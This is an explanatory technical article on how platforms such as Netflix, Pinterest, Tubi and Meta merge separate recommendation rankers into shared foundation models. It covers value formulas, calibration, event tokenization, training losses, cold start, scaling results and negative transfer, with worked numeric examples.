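# Single foundation models for recommendation across feed, search, ads and notifications

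## Separate rankers and what merging them means

A recommender system is software that picks the few posts, videos, products or advertisements a person will see from a very large stock. Large platforms run recommenders on many *surfaces*, such as a home feed, a page of search results, an ad slot or a notification. Until recently, a typical surface had its own *ranker*, a model that scores candidate items for one person at one moment so that the system can put them in order. Meta, Netflix, LinkedIn, Pinterest and other companies are now replacing many of these rankers with *recommendation foundation models*, large models that they train on the behaviour of many users and reuse for several surfaces or tasks. The companies mostly cite cost and accuracy as reasons for the change. It also bears on how platforms direct attention, since one model that serves every surface might be a more general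 optimizer of what people look at than many rankers that each serve one, depending largely on what a company has merged.

### From millions of items to one screen

When a person opens an app, the platform has too many items to examine each one closely in the time available, so engineers split the work into stages. The first stage, *retrieval* or candidate generation, uses a method that needs little compute per item to discard nearly everything. According to a Meta engineering post on its ad-retrieval system Andromeda, retrieval cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, and larger ranking models then choose the ads the person sees. Retrieval handles about a thousand times as many ads as the later stages, so it can use very little compute on each. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, describes a similar process for social media in the Knight First Amendment Institute's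 *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Candidate generation leaves a few hundred posts, and it need not be accurate because the ranker decides their order.

For each remaining item, the ranker then predicts the probability of several actions, such as the person clicking on the post, liking it or hiding it. A company may care more about revenue, or about whether people still use the product next year, but Narayanan points out that nobody has a good way to connect such outcomes to the choice of a single post. Clicks and likes give feedback on every item in the feed, so developers use engagement as a proxy for those goals, though they know its limits.

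A *value formula* turns these predictions into one ranking score. It is a weighted sum, with weights that the company sets:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is that action's weight. Suppose the weights are 1 for a click, 5 for a like and −20 for a hide. The ranker predicts probabilities of 0.10, 0.02 and 0.005 for post A, and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.001 for post B.

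- Post A: 1 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 − 20 × 0.005 = 0.10
- Post B: 1 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.03 − 20 × 0.001 = 0.19

B ranks first, although the person is more likely to click on A. If the weights change to 1, 2 and −3 and the predictions stay the same, A scores 0.125, B scores 0.117, and A ranks first. The order changes only because the company has changed how much it values a like or a hide.

Real formulas have this shape with more terms. In 2018 Facebook began to rank by "meaningful social interactions". Narayanan reconstructs this measure from company statements and leaked documents as a weighted sum of predicted interactions, adjusted for how close the user is to the poster. Twitter published its weights in 2023, but the formula was missing from the released code because Twitter adjusts the weights often and stores them separately, according to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does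 it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Predicted negative feedback had a high weight, and the formula apparently contained no term for passive behaviour such as pausing over a post. The predicted actions in the company's 2026 release do include dwell time, along with replies, blocks and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026) gives more detailed numbers, but they should be treated with some care because they come from an outsider's reading of X's code with the help of an AI tool. By that reading, the model makes about sixty predictions per post, and a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The weights multiply the predicted probabilities for a single viewer and take no account of how many likes a post already has, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need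 large weights to affect the order. For example, if a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it, the two terms are +0.025 and −0.023, which nearly cancel.

Even within one feed, several pieces of software affect the final order. On the same reading, X adjusts the sum by multiplying the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and the score of most posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. It then rearranges the top of the list for variety. Afterwards, a separate component inserts the ads, and it can move *organic content* (posts that nobody paid to have shown) so that ads appear only beside suitable posts.

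Adding up the probabilities of different actions makes sense only if each probability is about right. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. Among posts to which a ranker assigns a 3 per cent chance of a like, about 3 in 100 should get one. Suppose the true chance of a like for post B is 1 per cent. Its score under the original weights should then have been 0.09, and the system put it ahead of A by mistake. Calibration is one of the things that slow merging. Pinterest's *UniPinRec* (2026) lists it among the dependencies that have so far kept the company's merged model from replacing a later-stage ranker.

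### How rankers learn

Most systems predict what a person will do from what similar people did with similar items. The record of behaviour is by far the richest evidence for this. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos, assuming videos average 20 seconds and half are skipped.

For years, engineers turned such records into features by hand. A feature is an input to the model, such as the number of comedies a person watched in the past week. Newer systems leave more of that work to training. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a user or an item as a point in space, so that nearby points stand for similar tastes or similar content. Nobody has to specify what each number means. The idea has roots in a competition that Netflix opened in 2006 with the release of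 100 million film ratings. Researchers found that an algorithm could recover hidden attributes of films, in effect their genres, from the ratings alone.

A *transformer* is the type of neural network behind large language models. For each element in a sequence, it calculates how much weight to give every other element available to it. The elements are pieces of text in a language model, while in a recommender they are entries in an *event sequence*, the time-ordered record of what one person viewed, clicked, searched for or skipped. *Pretraining* is a first, general round of training on a very large number of these records, typically to predict the next event. *Fine-tuning* is a further, usually shorter round on data for one job.

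Companies judge a new ranker by an *A/B test*, in which randomly chosen users get the new system and the rest keep the old one. Tests on logged data are easier to run, but they measure how well a model predicts reactions to choices the old system made, and the two kinds of test can give different results. In *TubiFM* (2026), from the streaming service Tubi, one model that ranks titles, rows and search results beat strong specialised models on logged data in all three tasks. In live A/B tests, a model of the same design improved on the existing systems for rows and search, but for titles it only matched them on the viewing metric.

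### How one homepage came to need many rankers

Netflix is an example of how separate rankers accumulate without anyone planning it. Its homepage is a grid, so Netflix has to choose which rows a person sees (comedies, new releases, titles available only on Netflix) and which titles fill each row. In the conference talk *One model to rule recommendations*, Netflix engineer Feng (2025) lists other places that need recommendations: a search page, a children's homepage with its own requirements, and a mobile feed that runs in a single line. Netflix also now offers games and live streams alongside films and series. Over the years, teams built some models to rank videos and others to rank rows, some for shows a person had not yet watched and some for shows already in progress. ZenML's summary of Netflix's own account gives "Continue Watching" and "Today's Top Picks" as examples of these specialised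 models. Netflix's slides for the MLSys conference also list choosing artwork for a title and recommending the next episode.

There were good reasons to build separate rankers. The tasks differ in what the system knows when a request arrives. Search starts from typed text, a "more like this" list starts from a title, and the page people see before they type anything relies only on what the system knows about the person. The tasks may also favour different methods. At Netflix, Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues found that different network designs did best at different recommendation tasks (*Deep learning for recommender systems*). A team that was improving one surface and had to pass its own A/B tests also had good reason to build its own model.

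Advertising multiplies the number of separate rankers. *Meta Lattice* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each pair of a domain, such as news ads or video ads, and an objective, such as clicks or purchases, as a separate problem. Modern recommenders have thousands of these pairs, and each has traditionally required its own model.

### The two reasons for merging

Engineers complain most often about upkeep. According to Feng, one model at Netflix used a count of a person's actions from the viewing history, another used counts over several time windows, and a third computed how similar past titles were to a candidate title. Teams had to maintain all these slightly different versions of the same facts. They also duplicated the work of defining labels, the outcomes that a model learns to predict, and each new use started almost from scratch. *Joint Modeling of Search and Recommendations Via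 an Unified Contextual Recommender (UniCoRn)* (Bhattacharya, Ostuni and Lamkhede, 2024), also from Netflix, calls the result technical debt, meaning future work created by a quick solution today. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025), from LinkedIn, similarly describes systems with thousands of predictive models whose maintenance takes extensive manual work on features.

Hardware is another cost of running separate rankers. Larger recommendation models predict better, but no company can afford to enlarge thousands of them. Luo and colleagues say that engineers therefore concentrate on a few important models and miss the gains on the rest. With fewer models to run, the company can afford to make each one bigger.

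Separate rankers also split the training data. If each surface trains only on its own records, the ranker for a small surface sees few examples, and rare actions such as purchases may hardly appear in them. A person's searches from yesterday may be very useful for ranking today's feed, yet the feed's ranker may never receive them. Luo and colleagues base their argument for pooling the data on a result from learning theory, which is that models need fewer examples and make smaller errors when they learn related tasks together. The result depends on the tasks being related. If users behave differently on two surfaces, training on both can pull the network in opposite directions and worsen its predictions on one of them, which is called *negative transfer*. Luo and colleagues report that naive merging made training unstable and predictions worse.

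Both reasons come from the engineers who built the merged systems, but one is better supported than the other. Feng offers a chart of applications and successful A/B tests but no effect sizes, and none of these engineers says how many hours of maintenance a merger saved. The gain from pooled data is easier to check, because a company can train a model with and without the other surface's records and compare the results. Bhattacharya and colleagues made such comparisons and report that their merged model equalled or beat the separate ones on each task.

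Neither reason requires the surfaces to share an objective. A company can stop duplicating features and pool its data while each surface keeps its existing objective.

### Four degrees of merging

Systems that their makers describe in nearly the same words differ greatly in how much they share. Four degrees cover most of the range.

1. A shared representation of the user. One model turns a person's event sequence into an embedding, and each surface keeps its own ranker, which takes the embedding as one of its inputs.
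2. A shared backbone with surface heads. The *shared backbone* is the set of layers that all surfaces use, and it does most of the computation. A *surface head* is a small part of the network that serves one surface only and turns the backbone's output into that surface's predictions.
3. A shared large teacher. The company trains one model that is too large to answer live requests. Smaller, separate rankers then learn to copy its predictions, a procedure with the name *distillation*, or receive some of its stored outputs as inputs.
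4. One model that makes the choices on every surface for a *joint goal*, which is one objective counted over all surfaces together, such as total time in the app.

Sharing a representation, backbone or teacher can make every prediction more accurate and still leave each surface with its own value formula. A joint goal changes what counts as a good choice. Suppose a platform can send one of two notifications. The first has a 6 per cent chance of being opened, after which the person would stay for 10 minutes. The second has a 4 per cent chance, and the person would stay for 40. A ranker that maximises opens sends the first. The expected time in the app is 0.6 minutes for the first and 1.6 for the second, so a ranker that maximises time sends the second.

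The phrase "one model" in a company's statements can mean any of the four degrees. Feng describes Netflix's bet as one foundation model for all recommendation uses, but each application still has its own model on top. Those models can include the pretrained network as a component, fetch ready-made embeddings from a central store, or start from a fine-tuned or distilled copy. That is mainly degree 1, with some of degree 3. A year earlier, Bhattacharya and colleagues, also at Netflix, meant a single trained ranker that takes the name of the task as one of its inputs and produces search results, suggestions before a search and "more like this" lists. This comes closest to degree 2, with the task label in place of the surface heads. The ranker scores each request separately, and they describe no total that it maximizes over all requests.

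Meta's Lattice combines degrees 2 and 3. Its networks share a backbone and have a small module for each objective, and the smaller models that serve live requests are trained by distillation from large teacher models. Luo and colleagues speak of unification, but they build one model for each group of related problems, and their reported deployment covers only advertising.

Some mergers combine stages of the recommendation pipeline. Pinterest's UniPinRec uses one network for retrieval and an early stage of ranking, which two networks used to handle in sequence. This removes duplicated computation but does not by itself connect one surface to another. Pinterest's engineers plan to extend UniPinRec to search and ads.

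## Pooling a person's activity from every surface

Pinterest and Netflix both use the lightest degree of merging, in which the surfaces share a model of the user but keep their own rankers. Each company trains that model on event sequences that combine a person's activity from several surfaces. Tubi pools events the same way but uses the shared model to rank.

### Turning an event into a token

The elements that a transformer reads are called *tokens*. In a recommender, tokens have to represent events with several parts. In *PinFM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe four parts for Pinterest's model of the same name: the time, the type of action (such as a save, click or hide), the surface and the item's identifier. They collect up to 16,000 actions per person over two years, sort them by time and cut the list into segments of a few hundred events.

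For each event, the model looks up an embedding for the item, one for the action and one for the surface, and adds them:

token = item embedding + action embedding + surface embedding

If a person saves an item in the home feed and later clicks on it among related items, the tokens for the two events share the same item term. What the model learns about the item therefore applies on both surfaces, while the surface term lets the model treat the two events differently. The published formula has no term for time, which is used only to order the events.

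PinFM has more than 20 billion parameters, nearly all of them in its item embeddings. Pinterest has far too many items to give each its own row in an embedding table, so the engineers built eight smaller tables, each with 80 million rows of 32 numbers, or about 20.5 billion numbers in total. A fixed rule maps an item's identifier to one row in each table, and the eight rows together form an embedding of 256 numbers. Two items may share a row in one table but very rarely share all eight. The transformer that reads the sequences has only a tiny share of the parameters, so PinFM is not comparable to a language model with 20 billion parameters.

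Netflix keeps more detail about each event. Feng groups the details into when the event happened, where it happened (country, device, page and row) and what happened (the title, the kind of interaction and how long it lasted). *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026), from Netflix Research, compresses the action, its context and the title's metadata into a single token per event, because a transformer can read only a limited number of tokens at once. Finer tokens preserve more about each event but leave room for fewer events.

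Tubi, by contrast, writes a person's history as what *TubiFM* calls a user story, with several tokens for each event. A watch event records the title, how long the person watched, the surface, the row, and the day and hour. A search event records the text and the time, even if the person then watched nothing. Typing "fog" produces three events, for "f", "fo" and "fog". A marker separates sessions more than an hour apart. An average story has about 44 events and 560 tokens, or roughly 13 tokens per event, so Tubi's limit of 1,024 tokens holds about 80 events. PinFM's live version reads only 256 tokens, but they hold about 256 events.

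The extra detail about time helps. When Tubi's engineers removed the session markers and their time fields, the model placed the right title in its top eight for 54.1 per cent of searches, down from 56.7 per cent. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a similar shift in ads ranking, from hand-built features to the order and timing of people's actions.

### Predicting the next event

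In next-event pretraining, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) at each position in the sequence is

loss = −log p(next item | events so far)

The loss is near 0 if the model gave the item the person chose a probability near 1, and large if it gave that item a low probability. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the person's next action serves as the label.

To calculate p exactly, the model would have to score every item on the platform at every position. Tubi can afford this with about 100,000 titles. Pinterest cannot, and instead compares the right item with a sample of others:

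loss = −log [ exp(h·z⁺/τ) / ( exp(h·z⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(h·zₖ/τ) ) ]

Here h is the model's summary of the events so far, z⁺ is the embedding of the item the person engaged with next, and each zₖ is the embedding of an item that other users in the same training batch engaged with. The product h·z is large when the two embeddings are similar, and τ controls how sharply the loss penalizes mistakes. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right item scores 0.8 and two other items score 0.5 and 0.2. The right item gets a probability of 0.95, and the loss is 0.05. If the right item instead scores 0.5 and the other two score 0.8 and 0.2, its probability drops to 0.05 and the loss rises to 3.05.

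Xu and colleagues at Netflix also use sampling, scoring the right title against a random 1 per cent of the alternatives. Before the comparison, they shrink the model's summary from 4,096 numbers to 512. They estimate that, with a million possible outputs, this cuts the output step's computation to about a thirty-fifth. They did not measure the speed-up in training, but the reduction matters because Netflix regularly repeats its pretraining, each time on 2 trillion tokens of behaviour.

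Unlike in language, some "next events" in recommendation are bad outcomes, such as a person hiding an item, and a model trained to predict these as well as saves would be a poor guide to what to show. Pinterest's engineers therefore train the model to predict only the actions on a list they consider positive. They tested different lists by their effect on the ranker that later uses the model. Compared with a list containing only saves, a list with every action except hides and clickthroughs reduced the rate at which people hid items in the ranker's top three by 4.1 per cent and raised the rate of saves by 0.19 per cent. When the engineers put clickthroughs back in, the reduction in hides shrank to 1.76 per cent and saves fell by 0.2 per cent. The same list is used in pretraining for every surface, so even a company that keeps a separate value formula for each surface makes one shared decision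 about which behaviour is worth predicting.

### Predicting several events at once

Next-event training treats only the next event as correct. Someone who will watch two films this weekend may watch them in either order, yet the loss penalises the model for putting the second film first. *Multi-token prediction* instead trains the model to predict several future events. PinFM sums the loss over every positive item within a window after the current event. In offline tests on the home feed ranker, this raised saves among the top three items by 0.42 per cent and cut hides by 1.27 per cent.

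Chen and colleagues also tried a term that trains the model hardest at the sequence length the live rankers use. It lifted the gain in saves to 0.95 per cent, but hides rose to 2.43 per cent above the baseline, so whether the term is an improvement depends on how much weight a company gives to hides.

Another reason for Netflix to look further ahead is that many recommenders save computation by calculating results in advance, and the person may have already watched the predicted title by the time it is shown. Xu and colleagues replayed old data to measure the effect of this delay. The quality of short-term viewing predictions fell by 31 per cent when they were a day old and 41 per cent when they were two days old. Predictions of a person's long-term taste changed by at most 4 per cent.

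Their loss gives each future title a weight that shrinks with time:

loss = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(titleᵢ | events so far), with wᵢ = rᵢ × 2^(−tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the number of hours until the person watches title i, so the weight halves every hour. The company sets the reward rᵢ, which can reflect watch time, whether the person finished the title, or a preference for fresh or varied titles. Like Pinterest's list of positive actions, this reward lets a company build its priorities into the shared model before any surface's ranker runs.

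With a target of five titles and predictions up to two days old, this loss improved results by 22 to 28 per cent on all three kinds of task that Xu and colleagues studied. When the system made predictions at request time, the loss helped only with long-term taste. On the other two kinds of task, the next title alone was the best target, and results got worse as the target grew.

Feng presented multi-token prediction in 2025 as a way to steer the model towards long-term behaviour and satisfaction. The loss in the 2026 paper does this only weakly. With a half-life of one hour, a title played a day later gets less than a ten-millionth of the weight of a title with the same reward played immediately. The method usefully widens the target from the next title to the next few, but this has little to do with whether a person will be happy with the subscription next year.

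### Items the model has never seen

A model learns an item's embedding from the behaviour of people who have already seen it, so a new item has no useful embedding. This is the *cold-start* problem, and a large shared model can make it worse. In PinFM, a new item's identifier still points to rows in the eight tables, but those rows were trained on other items. The first version of PinFM improved the home feed ranker overall in offline tests, but it lowered top-three saves by 4.4 per cent for items less than 28 days old and by 24 per cent for items less than a week old.

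Pinterest's engineers made three changes to the fine-tuning stage. They replaced the candidate's identifier with a random one 10 per cent of the time, to train the ranker to handle meaningless embeddings. They also randomly blanked out much of PinFM's output for recent items, more heavily for the newest, so that the ranker would rely on its other features. Finally, they added an embedding that Pinterest derives from the graph of connections between items and inserted an extra trainable token into the sequence. Together, these changes turned the 4.4 per cent loss into a 17.7 per cent gain.

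The paper's abstract reports a 20 per cent increase in engagement with new items, which appears to come from this offline change. The figure compares PinFM after the fixes with PinFM before them. Against a ranker without PinFM, the offline gain was 17.7 per cent, and the live gain was much smaller.

Netflix gives each title a second description that needs no viewing history. It combines data from a graph of relations between titles, text embeddings and labels assigned by human editors. During pretraining, the engineers hide the learned embedding of some titles, about as often as new titles appear in live use, so the model must make predictions from the description alone. Tubi takes the simplest approach, in which all new titles share one "unknown" token until the next vocabulary refresh, which happens about once a month. *TubiFM* justifies this on the grounds that the catalogue is small and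 Tubi's other systems already handle new titles.

### PinFM inside Pinterest's rankers

Pinterest pretrains a general model of user behaviour, then puts a copy in each surface's ranker. Engineers fine-tune the copy together with the rest of the ranker, but at about a tenth of the learning rate, so that the new data does not overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. The ranker keeps its other features and still predicts saves, clicks, shares and hides for its own surface.

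This second stage, fine-tuning, is essential. When the engineers froze the pretrained component and trained only the ranker around it, top-three saves on the home feed rose by 0.10 per cent and hides rose by 2.56 per cent. With fine-tuning, saves rose by 3.76 per cent and hides fell by 2.77 per cent.

The ranker could use the component to summarise a person's history once and apply that summary to every candidate, or it could append each candidate to the history so that the transformer could weight past events by their relevance to that item. Appending the candidate gave better predictions, with a gain in saves of 2.91 per cent against about 1.9 per cent for the single summary. But it could have required a great deal of computation, because a live request involves about a thousand candidates for each history, and the transformer would process the same history again for each one.

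Pinterest addresses this with the Deduplicated Cross-Attention Transformer, which processes the person's history once and stores the intermediate results for each layer. Each candidate then needs only a small calculation of its own, using the stored results. This raised the number of items the system could score per second by 600 per cent over ordinary attention. Chen and colleagues also compressed the item table to less than a third of its size, and a two-week A/B test found no loss from this. They report that the result was cost-neutral and only marginally increased response times.

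Although the paper describes a model for many applications, it reports live results for two surfaces. One is the home feed, and the other is Related Items, the list that appears after a person clicks on an item. The A/B tests, all statistically significant, gave these changes:

| Measure | Home feed | Related Items |
|---|---|---|
| Saves across all of Pinterest | +1.20% | +0.72% |
| Saves on the surface itself | +2.60% | +2.09% |
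| Saves of new items | +5.70% | −0.82% |

The first row shows that the extra saves did not simply come at the expense of other parts of the app. Saves of new items fell on Related Items because Pinterest judged the loss acceptable there and left out the cold-start fixes. On both surfaces, people also engaged with more items from topics they had not recently seen, which is evidence that a stronger model of past behaviour need not narrow what people look at.

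These tests show that PinFM was better than what Pinterest had before, but they cannot show how much of the gain came from pooling. The old rankers already had a transformer that processed the person's recent activity, with less than 0.2 per cent of PinFM's parameters. PinFM differed from that transformer in its size, its two years of pretraining data and its mix of surfaces.

### How far size helps at Netflix

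Netflix presented its foundation model in a March 2025 engineering post. ZenML's *Foundation Model for Large-Scale Personalized Recommendation*, a summary of the work, reports that the model was trained on hundreds of billions of interactions and that its quality rises with scale, as it does for language models. In his talk the same year, Feng said that Netflix had grown the model from a few million parameters to about a billion over roughly two and a half years and kept seeing gains, though he gave no figures for them. The company had stopped at that size because of limits on response time and cost. Netflix's rankers use the model in several ways, some of which do not require running it live.

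Xu and colleagues supply numbers. They grouped Netflix's recommendation problems into three categories and varied only the size of the transformer, with the data, the titles and the test period fixed. Their measure is *mean reciprocal rank*, which gives 1 if the title the person chose comes first in the model's list, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and averages the results. They then fitted a curve for each category:

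P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)^(−a)

P is the score, N is the number of transformer parameters, and N₀ and *a* determine how fast the score improves. As N grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches the ceiling P₀.

| | Long-term taste | Short-term viewing | Timing and availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted ceiling P₀ | 0.311 | 0.604 | 1.075 |
| Gain in the shadow test | +22.5% | +11.3% | +7.4% |

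The ceilings suggest where more computing power is worth buying. Short-term viewing was already close to its ceiling at the largest size, so Xu and colleagues expect little gain from further growth there, whereas long-term taste has room to improve even though its ceiling is low. The estimated ceiling for the third category, behaviour that depends on things like launch dates, is above 1, the highest value the measure can take, which Xu and colleagues attribute to estimation error. The curve's errors were 15 to 62 per cent smaller than those of the simple logarithm used in earlier work, but some of that improvement comes from having three adjustable numbers instead of two. Each ceiling also applies only to the data and training objective used to estimate it.

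The second row of the table comes from a one-week *shadow test* on a million users, in which the new model received real requests and Netflix logged its outputs without showing them to anyone. Netflix then compared the outputs with what people went on to do. A model with 1 billion transformer parameters beat one with 2 million in every category, and by 28.1 per cent on titles missing from the model's vocabulary.

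Users never saw the new model's recommendations, so the test did not measure any effect on them. Like a test on logged data, it shows only that the larger model better predicted what people chose from the existing system's pages. The larger model also had multi-token prediction and the descriptions for new titles, which the smaller one lacked. The shadow test is therefore evidence about all these changes together, and the scaling curves are better evidence about the effect of size. Xu and colleagues also report that the model has produced positive results in several A/B tests, but they give no numbers.

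### One journey, three prompts

Tubi's model, TubiFM, produces rankings, not just a shared representation. Tubi's engineers made it by further training Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, on about 20 million user stories. Each story is a single string of tokens, so they can get different rankings by adding different endings to it.

- To rank titles, they add the opening of a new watch event, and the model predicts the title that comes next.
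- To rank rows, they add the surface, and the model predicts the row.
- To rank search results, they add the words the person has typed and the opening of a watch event that starts from search, and the model predicts the title.

The model scores every title or row in one pass, with no separate retrieval stage and no output head for each surface. In the offline tests, the engineers also trained three single-task models with the same network and training recipe, each on a reduced form of the stories. The unified model placed the right answer in its top eight more often than the single-task models did, by 16.9 per cent for titles, 12.1 per cent for search and 2.5 per cent for rows.

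Results were less favourable in the live tests, which each ran for a week on millions of users. Total viewing time from search rose by 3.9 per cent, and by 20 per cent for long or rare queries. Better ranking of rows raised viewing time by 0.30 per cent. For titles the change was +0.14 per cent, which is not statistically significant, although this task had shown the largest offline gain over a specialist. The old system for titles was mature, with more than a dozen retrieval components and a separate ranker. Tubi adopted the new model for search and rows but not for titles. On all three tasks, the new model cut the time within which 99 per cent of requests finish from about 500 milliseconds to 200.

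### Does behaviour on one surface predict behaviour on another?

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues compare their model with a version trained without the other surfaces' events. The frozen version of PinFM, a pooled model, was almost useless to the home feed until engineers adapted it, but this doesn't settle whether pooling helps. Pretraining never included a candidate item at the end of a history, so the unfamiliar format may have contributed to the failure as much as the pooled content did.

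Tubi's search test comes closest to a clean comparison. Its search specialist used only queries and the viewing that resulted from them. Adding people's other viewing raised the share of searches with the right title in the top fifty from 63 to 76 per cent. What people watch while browsing evidently helps predict what they mean when they search, which makes sense when a query is only two or three letters long.

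The comparison for titles is harder to interpret. The title specialist was missing both the searches and the names of the rows in which people had found their titles. A row name like "Continue Watching" reveals a good deal about the title in that row, and Tubi's format allows the prompt to name the row. If the offline test used that form, part of the 16.9 per cent comes from the row name rather than from search. For rows, the specialist already had the right answer in its top eight 81 per cent of the time, so the other events could add little.

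Tubi's live results also do not isolate the value of pooling. The old search ranker already had the viewer's full watch history as an input, so the 3.9 per cent gain cannot come from giving search access to that history. It reflects a different model that processes the same history in more detail, in order, and together with past searches.

Some support from outside video comes from Spotify. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) describes written profiles of users' tastes that the company generates largely from listening behaviour. Adding these profiles to Spotify's existing embeddings raised a standard measure of search ranking quality by 2.2 per cent and the mean reciprocal rank for predicting future tracks by 0.6 per cent. The profiles therefore helped more with search than with predicting listening. They also draw on other interaction signals and, for some users, direct feedback, so listening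 data may not account for all of the gains.

In each of these cases the two surfaces are similar. A person browsing for a film and a person searching for one are choosing from the same catalogue, in the same app, for much the same reason. Ads come from a different stock of items, and notifications reach people who are doing something else. Pooled histories may also help with ads and notifications, but a gain in film search is weak evidence that they do.

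## One network with a part for each surface

PinFM leaves each Pinterest surface with its own ranker. In the second degree of merging, surfaces also share most of the ranker, and each keeps only a small head. During training, a click in the home feed updates the shared backbone and the home feed's head but not the search head. A surface with little data gets a backbone it could not have trained alone, but its predictions depend on parameters that training may have tuned mainly for other surfaces.

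### How surfaces interfere with each other

Engineers train such a network to minimise a weighted sum of losses, one for each surface:

total loss = Σₛ λₛ Lₛ(θ, φₛ)

Here θ is the set of shared parameters, φₛ the parameters of the head for surface s, Lₛ the prediction error on that surface, and λₛ a weight that the company sets. The sum measures weighted prediction error, not minutes in the app. When surfaces compete for the same parameters, the weights affect which surface's predictions improve.

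Training moves θ in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient of the total is the weighted sum of the surfaces' gradients. As a toy example, let θ be a single number that sets how much the model raises an item's score if the person saw the item yesterday. In the feed, people rarely want the same item again, so the best value is −1. In search, people often look for something they have seen before, so the best value is +1. With equal weights and squared errors, the losses are

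L(feed) = (θ + 1)² and L(search) = (θ − 1)²

At θ = 0.5, the feed's gradient is 3 and search's is −1, so the total is 2. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 0.3, which lowers the feed's loss from 2.25 to 1.69 and raises search's from 0.25 to 0.49. Training stops at θ = 0, where the two gradients are 2 and −2 and cancel. Each loss is then 1, whereas two separate rankers could each have reached 0. If the feed supplies 90 per cent of the examples, and so counts nine times as much as search, training stops at θ = −0.8, where the feed's loss is 0.04 and search's is 3.24.

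*Joint Modeling in Recommendations* (2025), a survey of the field, gives two main causes for this sort of *negative transfer*. One task's gradient can be so large that it dominates the shared parameters, as in the nine-to-one case, or the tasks' gradients can point in opposite directions. A company can correct domination by changing the loss weights. But no choice of weights brings both losses in the example to zero. That would take separate parameters or a model that can respond differently to the same input on each surface.

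Transfer can also be one-way, with data from one domain improving predictions in another but not the reverse. In *CDC* (2025), a method for deciding which domains to train together, the best training data for a group of domains may therefore exclude some of those domains. The effect also depends on which other domains are present. For example, a general clothing page may suffer if it is trained with only men's or only women's fashion. A company therefore cannot learn much about merging many surfaces by testing them two at a time.

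### Experts and gates

One way to reduce interference is a *mixture of experts*. Engineers replace part of the backbone with several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and give each task a *gate*, a small network that sets how much each expert contributes to that task:

output for task t = Σₖ gₜₖ(x) fₖ(x)

Here x is the input, fₖ is the output of expert k, and the gate's weights gₜₖ are positive and add up to 1. In the toy example, suppose one expert learns θ = −1 and another learns θ = +1. If the feed's gate gives them weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the feed in effect uses θ = −0.9, and its loss drops from 1 to 0.01. Search can do the same with the weights reversed. Training adjusts the gates along with the rest of the network, so nobody assigns the experts to tasks by hand.

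The gates do not always learn to keep conflicting tasks apart. *Measure Domain's Gap* (2025) reports tests of PLE, which reserves some experts for each task and shares the rest, on a public film-ratings dataset. PLE still showed significant negative transfer when younger and older viewers were treated as separate domains.

A larger network may have enough capacity to learn conflicting patterns. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) compares training on four categories of Amazon data jointly with training on each separately. Joint training worsened the predictions of TIGER, a conventional generative recommender, but improved those of a large pretrained model. The report credits the large model's capacity and the general patterns it learned in pretraining, but the comparison cannot separate their effects. If capacity is the main reason, companies will be able to merge more surfaces as their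 models grow.

### Why a pooled click rate distorts an ad auction

A merged network can order the items on each surface well and still get the level of its probabilities wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of a platform's ad traffic is in the feed, where people click on 1 per cent of ads, and 10 per cent is in search, where they click on 5 per cent. The average click rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

A model that predicts this average everywhere gets total clicks right, but it overstates feed clicks by 40 per cent and understates search clicks by 72 per cent.

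Advertisers often pay only when someone clicks, so the platform has to estimate what showing an ad is worth. Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022), in *On the Factory Floor*, describe Google's model for search ads and note that predicted click rates in such systems feed directly into this estimate. In the simplest version,

value of showing the ad = bid per click × predicted click rate

Suppose advertiser A bids $1 per click, and advertiser B bids $12 per thousand showings whether or not anyone clicks. In the feed, a thousand showings of A's ad are worth $10, but the pooled prediction puts their value at $14. A wins, and the platform earns $2 less than it would have from B. In search, a thousand showings of A's ad are worth $50, but the pooled prediction is still $14. A wins again, but B would win with a bid of $15, less than a third of what A's ad is worth.

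If every advertiser bid per click, the error would not change which ad wins on a given surface, because it would multiply every ad's value by the same factor. It would still matter when the platform compares an ad with something that has no predicted click rate, such as a minimum price.

The usual repair is a *calibration layer*, a small function that adjusts the model's output after the main network has run. A common form works on the log-odds of a probability p, which are log(p / (1 − p)):

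corrected log-odds = aₛ × predicted log-odds + bₛ

If each surface has its own a and b, and a = 1, the feed in the example needs b = −0.34 and search needs b = +1.31. A single layer for all traffic would change nothing, because the average prediction of 1.4 per cent is already correct. Zhan, Shen and colleagues, engineers at Pinterest, found this problem in a model that predicts ad clicks in both the home feed and search. They replaced the shared calibration layer with one for each surface, which improved results in online experiments. But calibration cannot undo negative transfer, because it raises or lowers all of a surface's predictions together and so cannot fix a badly ordered list.

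### Which ads models Meta merges

Meta's Lattice, which has one model for each group of related problems, limits interference partly by restricting what goes into a group. Luo and colleagues merge domains that share many users or items. They group news ads with video ads, which reach the same users, but keep Marketplace separate because its items are different. They also separate objectives by how soon and how often people give feedback. Clicks, likes and follows are frequent and immediate, so they go in one group, and purchases go in another. If the objectives within a group are still too different, for instance because their gradients conflict, engineers can split the group further. Privacy policies may also rule out a merger.

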